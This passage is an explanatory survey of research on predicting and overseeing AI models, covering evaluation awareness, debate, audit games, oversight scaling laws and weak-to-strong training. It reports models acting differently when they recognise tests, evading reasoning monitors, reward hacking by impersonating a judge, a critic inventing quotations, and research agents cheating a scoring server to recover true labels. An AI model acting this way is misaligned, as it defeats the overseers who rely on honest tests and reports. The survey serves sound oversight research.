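These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. A model can work out one short answer as it processes a question, and further training can teach it to report some property of that answer. But it doesn't calculate, during any one conversation, how often it gives in to users across hundreds of them. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation themselves, and it seems plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

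### Predicting decisions from beliefs

An outsider can forecast a model's behaviour much better by inferring what the model believes than by asking it what it would do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. In one area, each case was a patient who might have kidney disease. Some questions were about how likely the disease was, and others were about whether to test the patient under various instructions, costs or betting odds.

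Smolin and Wilder represent everything a model thinks about a case by a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease. They estimate z from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest. Suppose the instruction is to test anyone whose chance of disease is above a threshold τ. In a simple version of their formula, the odds that the model orders the test are

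( [z / (1 − z)] ÷ [τ / (1 − τ)] )^β,

where β measures how strictly the model follows the threshold. Take a model with z = 0.6 and β = 3. For a threshold of one third, the odds are (1.5 ÷ 0.5)³ = 27 to 1, so the model orders the test 96% of the time. For a threshold of two thirds, they are (1.5 ÷ 2)³, or about 0.42 to 1, so it orders the test 30% of the time. With a very large β it would order the test every time in the one case and never in the other. More capable models came closer to this.

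For the most capable models, the inferred belief explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers that Smolin and Wilder had held back. It also ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for the best models were also accurate for a type of instruction and a subject area that they had left out when fitting their formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

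In this respect, models have become easier to predict as they have become more capable. Bellot and colleagues' observer couldn't predict the medical AI because nobody knew what it believed about patients who took the drug. Asking the AI related questions might reveal those beliefs, but this is an inference, and it depends on the AI answering in line with the beliefs it acts on. The models Smolin and Wilder tested had no reason to mislead the researchers. Even in Werewolf, a party game in which one player secretly works against the rest, the models were judging transcripts from an honest player's position.

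### Predicting success without running the agent

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) predicted how well an AI agent would do at a set of tasks without letting it attempt any of them. They started with 500 recorded attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. At each of the 10,388 steps, they calculated how likely each of 100 models would have been to take the recorded action. Two models get different patterns of probabilities if, for example, one is often more likely to open a cupboard where the other would walk away. After removing differences in how confident the models are overall, they treated these patterns as positions on a map.

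Researchers predicted a model's success rate on 50 new ALFWorld tasks from how its nearest neighbours on a map of models had done. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.88, with a typical error of 9 percentage points. Predictions based on the model's size alone had a correlation of 0.63.

Neighbours also tended to act alike. On one task that every model in the comparison completed, a model and four of its five nearest neighbours took the same short route, while three of the five models closest to it in size took longer ones.

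The map worked less well on a set of tasks involving web pages, where it had a correlation of only 0.28, compared with 0.64 for size. It also requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to actions, which developers of closed models may not provide, and somebody must already have run the other models.

Outsiders can predict models this well, even though a model's account of itself is nearly worthless, because they don't need that account. Smolin and Wilder, like Fujikawa and colleagues, measure a model's answers or its probabilities instead of relying on what it says about its own tendencies. Measured behaviour was also the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments.

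The correlations also measure different things. The 0.88 for the map means that Fujikawa and colleagues could tell fairly well which of 100 models would succeed more often. The 0.04 for self-description means that a model could hardly tell which situations would bring out more of its own bad behaviour. Someone could rank every model perfectly by average success without knowing which tasks the best one would fail.

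All three studies predict rates or tendencies, or answers to questions much like ones the model has already answered. None of them involves a model that both learns the forecast and has a reason to prove it wrong.

### Do models outguess each other?

The most direct test would be to have two equally capable models play many rounds of matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors and count how often each correctly predicts the other's move. Such experiments seem rare, though a brief search may miss some.

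*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) comes close to testing this. Six language models played rock-paper-scissors against each other and against themselves, for 50 rounds per pairing. The game rewards some wins more than others, so the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. The paper also tracks habits that an observant opponent could exploit, such as repeating the last move or switching to the move that would have beaten it.

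A 50-round match can reveal a crude habit, but it is too short to show a small advantage in prediction. An opponent who guesses "paper" every time against a player who follows the equilibrium strategy will be right about half the time. Over 50 rounds, luck alone could easily put that figure anywhere between 36% and 64%.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that language models also struggle to produce answers with the probabilities they are supposed to use. In one test, the model plays a single round of matching pennies and wins if the two coins match. The loser pays the winner $1.50 if the model showed heads and $1.00 if it showed tails. The model's equilibrium strategy is to show heads 40% of the time. In a nearly identical game with different wording, the models were less likely to look for that solution. They instead tried to work out what the opponent would think, and their choices became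 erratic.

*Level-k* thinking is a standard description of reasoning about an opponent's reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 always plays rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. A player who thinks exactly one level deeper than the opponent wins, but one who thinks two levels deeper loses, because scissors loses to rock. So a player who can think more levels deep than the opponent still needs to know which level the opponent is using.

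*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests both skills. In one version of its games, the model reads a description of an opponent that reasons at a level between 0 and 9, and has to reason one level deeper. In the other, it gets no description but can look up the opponent's past moves against other players, as an overseer might consult a system's record. The opponents reason at a fixed depth and don't adapt to the model, so the games test only half of the problem that two equal reasoners face.

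*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that a language model keeps the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game, whereas people change theirs as they learn. An overseer who worked out such a model's level could stay one step ahead of it as long as that level stayed the same.

A model can play badly even when it has some idea what its opponent will do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) traces models' difficulties to broken links between what they observe, what they believe and how they act. Its experiments use the models' internal activity to estimate what they believe about an opponent's strategy after up to 30 rounds. If a model can form a good forecast and then fail to use it, an overseer who sees it lose can't conclude that it would be bad at predicting the overseer. The three models tested are also well behind the best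 ones of late 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

More evidence exists about a less symmetrical case, in which a developer tests a model and the model recognises the test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and it may change what the model does. A model that has it is modelling its overseer, at least by inferring who wrote the prompt and why.

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Stronger models have since shown the same behaviour. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length.

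On November 17, 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests.

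Equal scores are harder to interpret if the newer model recognises more of the tests. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6 Astra already recognised some tests without writing that it had. If so, counts of recognised tests based on its written reasoning are too low.

How far off could a forecast be? Suppose a developer finds that a model breaks a rule in 1% of test samples. Suppose also that the model recognises 41.1% of the samples as tests and never breaks the rule in those. All the violations then come from the remaining 58.9%, so the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is

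1% ÷ 0.589 ≈ 1.7%.

If the model also recognised others without saying so, and only one sample in ten went unrecognised, the rate would be 10%. If it recognised every test, the developer would find no violations, however the model behaved outside tests.

These calculations assume the worst case, in which a model that recognises a test behaves perfectly. A model may instead recognise a test and do what it would have done anyway. But a developer can't assume that recognition makes no difference, because Højmark and colleagues' experiments with successive versions of o3 showed that a model's beliefs about its grader can affect its behaviour.

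A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test does what it thinks the tester wants, so the tester's forecast holds during testing but fails later, in ordinary use. The model isn't contrapredictive, because it doesn't set out to prove the forecast wrong and need not know that anyone made one.

Evaluation awareness may also have affected the prediction experiments. Some of the most advanced models in Blandfort and Pawar's study misbehaved so rarely in the tests of agents that there was no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that these models may have been well behaved, or may have recognised that they were being evaluated.

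OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI also tried to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating Astra's deployment on the company's own Codex traffic. In terms of the medical example, a realistic simulation raises p, the share of the record that resembles the new setting, but only to the extent that the model takes the simulation for real work.

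## Can an overseer check what it cannot predict?

Forecasts based on an AI model's measured behaviour are fairly good on average, but they can fail in new situations or when the model detects that it is being tested. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an entry for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, argue that prediction is the most basic problem in AI safety. To know that a system is safe, someone has to predict whether its actions will lead to outcomes in a *target set*, such as "humanity survives" or "the system doesn't lie to its operators". They call this the *prediction problem* and suspect it has no solution for systems more intelligent than people.

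### The argument from self-prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If there were a method of predicting with certainty that a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could use it to predict the result of its own deliberation.

So there is no such method. The second premise depends on the further claims that the method must be simpler than the system and that an intelligent system can use any method sufficiently simpler than itself. Like Scriven's argument, this one requires the system to be able to reproduce the prediction, but it doesn't require the system to want to prove anyone wrong.

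They offer the first premise as an intuition. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think nobody can know the result without weighing them. That is plausible for the exact conclusion of difficult reasoning, but a safety forecast is about a class of outcomes. Someone about to multiply 4,817 by 3,926 already knows that the answer will be even, barring mistakes. A system might similarly know that every option it is considering lies within the target set.

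To use the method on itself, a system needs a description of itself and enough time. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider withholding these, but call the idea ad hoc because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't do some fairly simple task. However, an overseer only has to keep certain files and computing time out of the system's reach, which is a security problem, though perhaps a hard one.

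The method also may not have to be simpler than the system, since an overseer with more computing power could run many copies of the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a predictor this complex might itself be a general intelligence, which someone would then have to predict. This is a good reason not to give the predictor any power to act, but it doesn't show that the prediction would be wrong.

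The argument also applies only to predictions made with certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that it doesn't rule out predicting safe behaviour with high probability, because people often make such predictions about themselves, such as being fairly confident that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They reply that the stakes are high enough to require provable margins of error, and that the good regulator theorem is an obstacle to probabilistic prediction too. The theorem is much too weak to show this, since even an overseer that always halts a system counts as a "model" of it. The demand for provable margins of error is more reasonable, and nobody can yet meet it for a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

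### Knowing who will win

A common reply is that we can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves. Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which convert into expected scores. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11,

or about 91%. Someone who couldn't find a single one of the stronger player's moves can still make this forecast.

We can use players' ratings to forecast who will win because we know that both players are trying to win. If the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose, the same ratings support the opposite forecast. Similarly, a more capable system is more likely to achieve its goals, which is reassuring only if we know what those goals are.

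Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection using the Go program AlphaGo. If a system's "goal" is just a summary of what it tends to do, we can't know the goal without already being able to predict the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze, then starts painting the ground red once it gets some paint. Writing a goal directly into a system would avoid the problem, but engineers don't build today's most capable systems that way.

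This seems right, and it agrees with Bellot and colleagues' finding that an observer who knows nothing about a system's goal can't use its record to predict its behavior in a new setting. But an overseer who sees each action before it takes effect doesn't have to predict which action the system will choose, only what that action will lead to.

### How a weak verifier can test a strong prover

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but a person can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a few seconds without knowing how the answer was found. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in a reasonable time, given the right evidence. Most experts think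 the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

A verifier can check more by asking questions. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You hide the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again, and ask your friend whether you swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, your friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

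This is an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. You can check your friend's claim without predicting the answers, because a dishonest friend would have to predict how your coin lands to fool you.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs with a single prover can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why this doesn't solve the problem of overseeing AI. Shamir's result needs a complete mathematical description of the computation, but many questions an overseer cares about depend on human judgement. Theorists treat that judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't see, and Shamir's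 result doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is still enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small share of the oracle's answers changed. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. Suppose a dishonest prover would have to falsify more than 5% of the answers to change the result. A hundred random checks would miss every false answer less than 0.6% of the time, whether there were a thousand answers or a billion. (The full method has more steps, because one answer may determine the next question.)

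One of their motivating examples is a long legal contract that an AI has written, but it isn't clear that a contract is robust in this sense. If a single bad clause among a thousand can ruin it, checking 100 clauses at random will miss that clause 90% of the time.

### Two provers who disagree

An opponent who knew where the bad clause was could point to it. This is the idea behind *debate*, a method for training AI systems proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss.

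One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she says 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. The second count is one too high, so Bob disputes it. Alice then has to split that half the same way, and after ten halvings in all they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that one number is prime. For numbers up to about a billion, the debate would take 30 halvings.

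The debate follows only the line of argument that Bob thinks Alice is least able to defend. Irving and colleagues compare this to judging a game of Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch another champion play against the first and count the score at the end.

They also worked out how the number of statements affects which problems a judge with limited computing time can settle, if both debaters play perfectly:

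| What the judge hears | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P |
| One statement from Alice | NP |
| One statement from Alice and a reply from Bob | A larger class called Σ₂P |
| A number of statements that may grow with the length of the question | PSPACE |

Unlike Shamir's result, this one still holds when the judge consults an oracle such as human judgement.

A judge may not need to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a method called cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. With about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which step Bob means and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge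 must read grows only as fast as the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who have nothing left to learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any study of scalable oversight.

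### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate works only if Bob can find the mistake in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, all of them needed, and neither debater can tell which step is wrong. Bob may be certain there is an error, but if he picks a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

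*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method in which the honest side needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements. But the honest side has to write out its argument in full, which for a piece of software would mean documenting how and why every part works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require this. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one of Bob's probabilities that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

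In the 100-step example, Bob could give each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't show that any of these figures is unreasonable. But a 1% chance of error in each of 100 steps is enough to leave her conclusion in doubt, so she loses.

However, Bob could do the same to an honest argument. If all 100 steps are true and Alice can prove each one, she can show that Bob's 99% should have been 100%, but that is a very small mistake. The method therefore guarantees that an honest prover wins only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. A programmer might make an argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single one is crucial.

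An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even without stability, and needs only a comparable amount of computing power. The method may therefore reject sound arguments, but shouldn't accept false ones very often. (An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who found and fixed the mistake are now co-authors.)

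### Honesty, balance and the judge

These theorems assume that the debaters have a reason to expose each other. Two copies of a model that preferred to cooperate could agree on a false answer, and the judge would hear no objection. The debaters must also be about equally able, or the better one might win whichever side it argued. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this is true.

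The judge's mistakes matter less if they are random. If 11 judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority will be right 99.97% of the time. But a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards any blind spot they all share, where 11 judges are no better than one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome people's existing beliefs. They collected 507 decisions from human judges about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due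 to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. None of the group methods clearly helped the AI judges.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI today are usually in the position of the judge who hears from only one model. In earlier experiments where that model argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. The model caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

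### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method. A Gemini model learned to solve hard mathematics problems, and its reward depended on whether a weaker Gemini model judged its answers correct. In the debate version, the first model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected a solution. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

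| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees the critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Checker that knows the right answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the perfect checker. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak later in training. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. Stable accuracy matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

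When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, letting the first model reply to the critic made up for part of the loss. They also told the first model to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the model's accuracy rose to about the usual level. They call this a fairly mild test. A model that had learned a dishonest goal of its own might behave differently.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Against a weaker judge, it often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solution had misread the question. The researchers think that, without such restrictions, exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. A word limit may not be enough when the true objection takes longer to explain.

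Their judge was also able to work through many of the problems itself. Debate may help less when researchers use it only to help a judge decide, without training the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Kenton and colleagues report that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

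In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters if the overseer is weaker than the system. They had language models of different strengths play four games against each other and gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They compared them with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

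They used the fitted trends to estimate how well *nested* oversight would work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeeded 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, using whatever number of steps works best.

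| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though it is much higher than the other rates. The trend in Debate is more encouraging, because judges improved as their general ability increased, while debaters hardly did. In Backdoor Code, however, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to detect.

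All the estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 or before, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but they show that the same capability gap can matter much more in some kinds of oversight than in others.

### The inspection game

An overseer who can't check everything may still be able to make misconduct unprofitable. Game theorists studied this problem in the 1960s in connection with arms-control agreements. Suppose a system gains g from misconduct that nobody detects and loses c if someone detects it. The overseer audits each action with probability p, and an audit always reveals misconduct. On average, misconduct gains the system

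(1 − p)g − pc,

which is zero or less if

p ≥ g / (g + c).

If g = 1 and c = 9, auditing 10% of actions is enough. With 5%, the system would gain 0.5 on average from each act of misconduct. With 11%, it would lose 0.1.

The overseer can tell the system the exact audit probability, p. As with a mixed strategy in matching pennies, knowing the probability doesn't help the system work out whether the overseer will audit a given action. The overseer doesn't need to predict the system. Auditing 11% of the outside changes that Codex reviews would take about 230 people, instead of the 2,100 needed to check them all.

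The audits have to be good at detecting misconduct. If an audit detects it with probability d, the condition becomes

p ≥ g / [d(g + c)].

If an audit detects misbehaviour 50% of the time (d = 50%), the overseer has to audit 20% of actions to deter it. If d is below 10%, even auditing every action isn't enough. False alarms raise the required audit rate because they punish honest behaviour too. If audits with d = 50% wrongly flag 20% of honest actions, the overseer has to audit about 31% of actions.

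The system must also be unable to foresee which actions the overseer will audit. Suppose the overseer audits 10 actions in every 100, and the system can recognise half of the other 90 as safe from audit. It can then misbehave in those 45 cases without risk of an audit. A model that can tell tests from real use has much the same advantage.

Finally, the penalty has to matter to the system. It isn't obvious what a fine or a dismissal would mean to an AI model, or whether it would care about being shut down. During training, a penalty can be a low reward, which changes the model whether or not it "minds". The same inequality should then apply to the average reward: if undetected cheating earns 1 and detected cheating earns −9, training will favour cheating over an honest reward of 0 whenever the overseer detects less than 10% of it. (This is an inference from the game.)

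Penalties work badly against misconduct that would put a system permanently beyond correction. If success were worth 1,000 to the system and the penalty for being caught were still only 9, the overseer would have to audit more than 99% of actions to deter it. It would be safer to check every action that could lead to such an outcome, or to make those actions impossible.

The overseer must keep auditing even when it finds nothing. If the audits work, the system behaves well, and the audits start to look like a waste of money. But if the overseer stops and the system finds out, the system can gain from misconduct again.

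### Copying, resetting and inspecting

AI developers can make a thousand copies of a model, put each in the same situation and count how many break a rule. If the true rate were 0.3%, a thousand independent runs would include at least one violation 95% of the time. This could give an overseer the kind of error margin Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask for, but only for situations that the model can't distinguish from real use.

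Developers can also reset a model after each test. Scriven's chooser learns from each use of secret data, but a model restarted from the same saved state retains nothing from earlier tests, so its developer can repeat a test with small changes to find out what affects the model's behaviour. This advantage disappears if the developer trains the model on the results, or if a later model reads about the test online.

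A developer can also record a model's internal activity as it makes a choice and compare this with what it writes, whereas a player in matching pennies sees only whether a human opponent chose heads or tails. The comparison could reveal misconduct that leaves no trace in the output, if researchers can interpret what they record.

These advantages put a developer in a stronger position than a model of equal general ability, although applying them to the theorems here is an inference. Not everyone responsible for an AI system has all these advantages. A company that rents access to someone else's model can usually repeat a question, but it can't see the model's internals or prevent the developer from changing the model.

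### How much would the two sides have to communicate?

If an overseer and an AI system simply agreed about what was good, there would be less need for auditing. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves how much communication such agreement can require. A group of N agents, which may be people or AI systems, has M objectives. They agree if their expected scores for each objective, on a scale from 0 to 1, are very likely to be within ε of each other. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of

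M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Perfect rationality and unlimited computing power don't reduce this. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the minimum, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it.

For a single overseer and a single system, the requirement can be small. With ten objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 266 bits, or about 33 characters of text. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this figure is only a rough guide. The requirement becomes impractical with very many objectives, as there might be if someone tried to list every human value.

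Nayebi also proves a stronger bound for methods in which each message can change beliefs only by a limited amount, and in which the agents first work out a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. The minimum is then on the order of

M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)],

where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe about a billion situations. With ν = 0.5, the same overseer and system would need about 20 billion bits.

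An overseer doesn't need this much agreement to reject a bad action. In cross-examination, the judge reads 23 bits about a million-step computation because it only has to settle one disputed step. Nayebi's bounds are about sharing expectations across whole objectives, so they are a stronger argument against specifying every value in advance than against checking particular claims.

Rare situations are also hard to check. Nayebi shows that two agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples to find a difference of ν, so a difference of one in a million could take about a million samples. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. The bound alone does not establish this, because a system would also have to find the unexamined situations and exploit them. But the bound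 supports Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on the situations where safety matters most instead of spreading it evenly.

The inspection game gives a rough idea of how to divide auditing effort. If the system loses 9 units when caught, the overseer needs to audit only about 1% of the actions where undetected misconduct would gain the system 0.1 units, but 91% of those where it would gain 91 units.

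## What happens when the supervisor is weaker than the model it trains?

Debate and auditing depend on an overseer that can recognise a bad answer, at least with help. On some tasks the overseer will often be wrong, and its judgements may be the only training data available for a more capable model. Weak-to-strong experiments measure what the more capable model learns from those judgements.

Burns and colleagues ran the first of these experiments at OpenAI in 2023:

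1. Train a small model on correctly labelled examples of a task, then have it label new ones. It gets some of them wrong.
2. Train a large model, the *student*, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

They score the result by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

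If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 100%.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. In one test, an old image-recognition model with 56.6% accuracy supervised two newer ones. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 42%.

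### Where the method worked and where it didn't

Most of the experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
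| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps in size | Higher, especially for large students, after training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10–20 points higher after extra training on the text of the replies |

The improvement on language tasks came from a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident answers even when they differ from the label. This term made small students slightly worse. In chess, a larger student recovered less of the performance gap than a smaller one with the same supervisor.

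The results were worst on the task closest to how developers commonly train assistants, which is to train a model to predict people's preferences and then use its predictions as rewards. Burns and colleagues concluded that this approach would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

AI agents have achieved the best PGR since then. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a supervisor with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 97% for about $18,000.

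Two of the agents' methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned. The first, which reached a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from the supervisor's confidence and the student's own assessment of the example. It replaces the labels with probabilities, trains the student on them, and repeats the process using the trained student's predictions. The second, which reached 93%, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, and favours judgements that stay the same when the two replies swap places.

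According to Anthropic, the agents' most effective method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

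The 97% figure also depended on true labels. The agents could submit predictions any number of times to a server that scored them against the true labels. Some agents cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which revealed the true label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but even agents that didn't cheat used the scores to choose among methods, which a supervisor without true labels couldn't have done.

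In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) report that students learned faster with a weak teacher's help and then overtook the teacher. A program checks the student's answers and supplies its rewards. The teacher is used only to strengthen the part of each training update that lies along the direction in which the teacher itself changed during training. Students reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than with the checker alone. Because the checker supplies reliable rewards, these results aren't comparable with a PGR from training on weak labels.

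### Why can a student beat its teacher?

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative, and mislabels 40% of them at random. A student trained on these labels can't learn which reviews the supervisor will get wrong, because the errors have no pattern. But it can learn that enthusiastic reviews are usually labeled "positive", and so end up more accurate than its labels. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

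Real supervisors' errors have patterns, so this can't be the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues think the large model can already do much of the task from its earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this for reinforcement learning. It finds that success with scarce data or unreliable rewards depends largely on what the model learned beforehand and on whether its written reasoning supports its answers.

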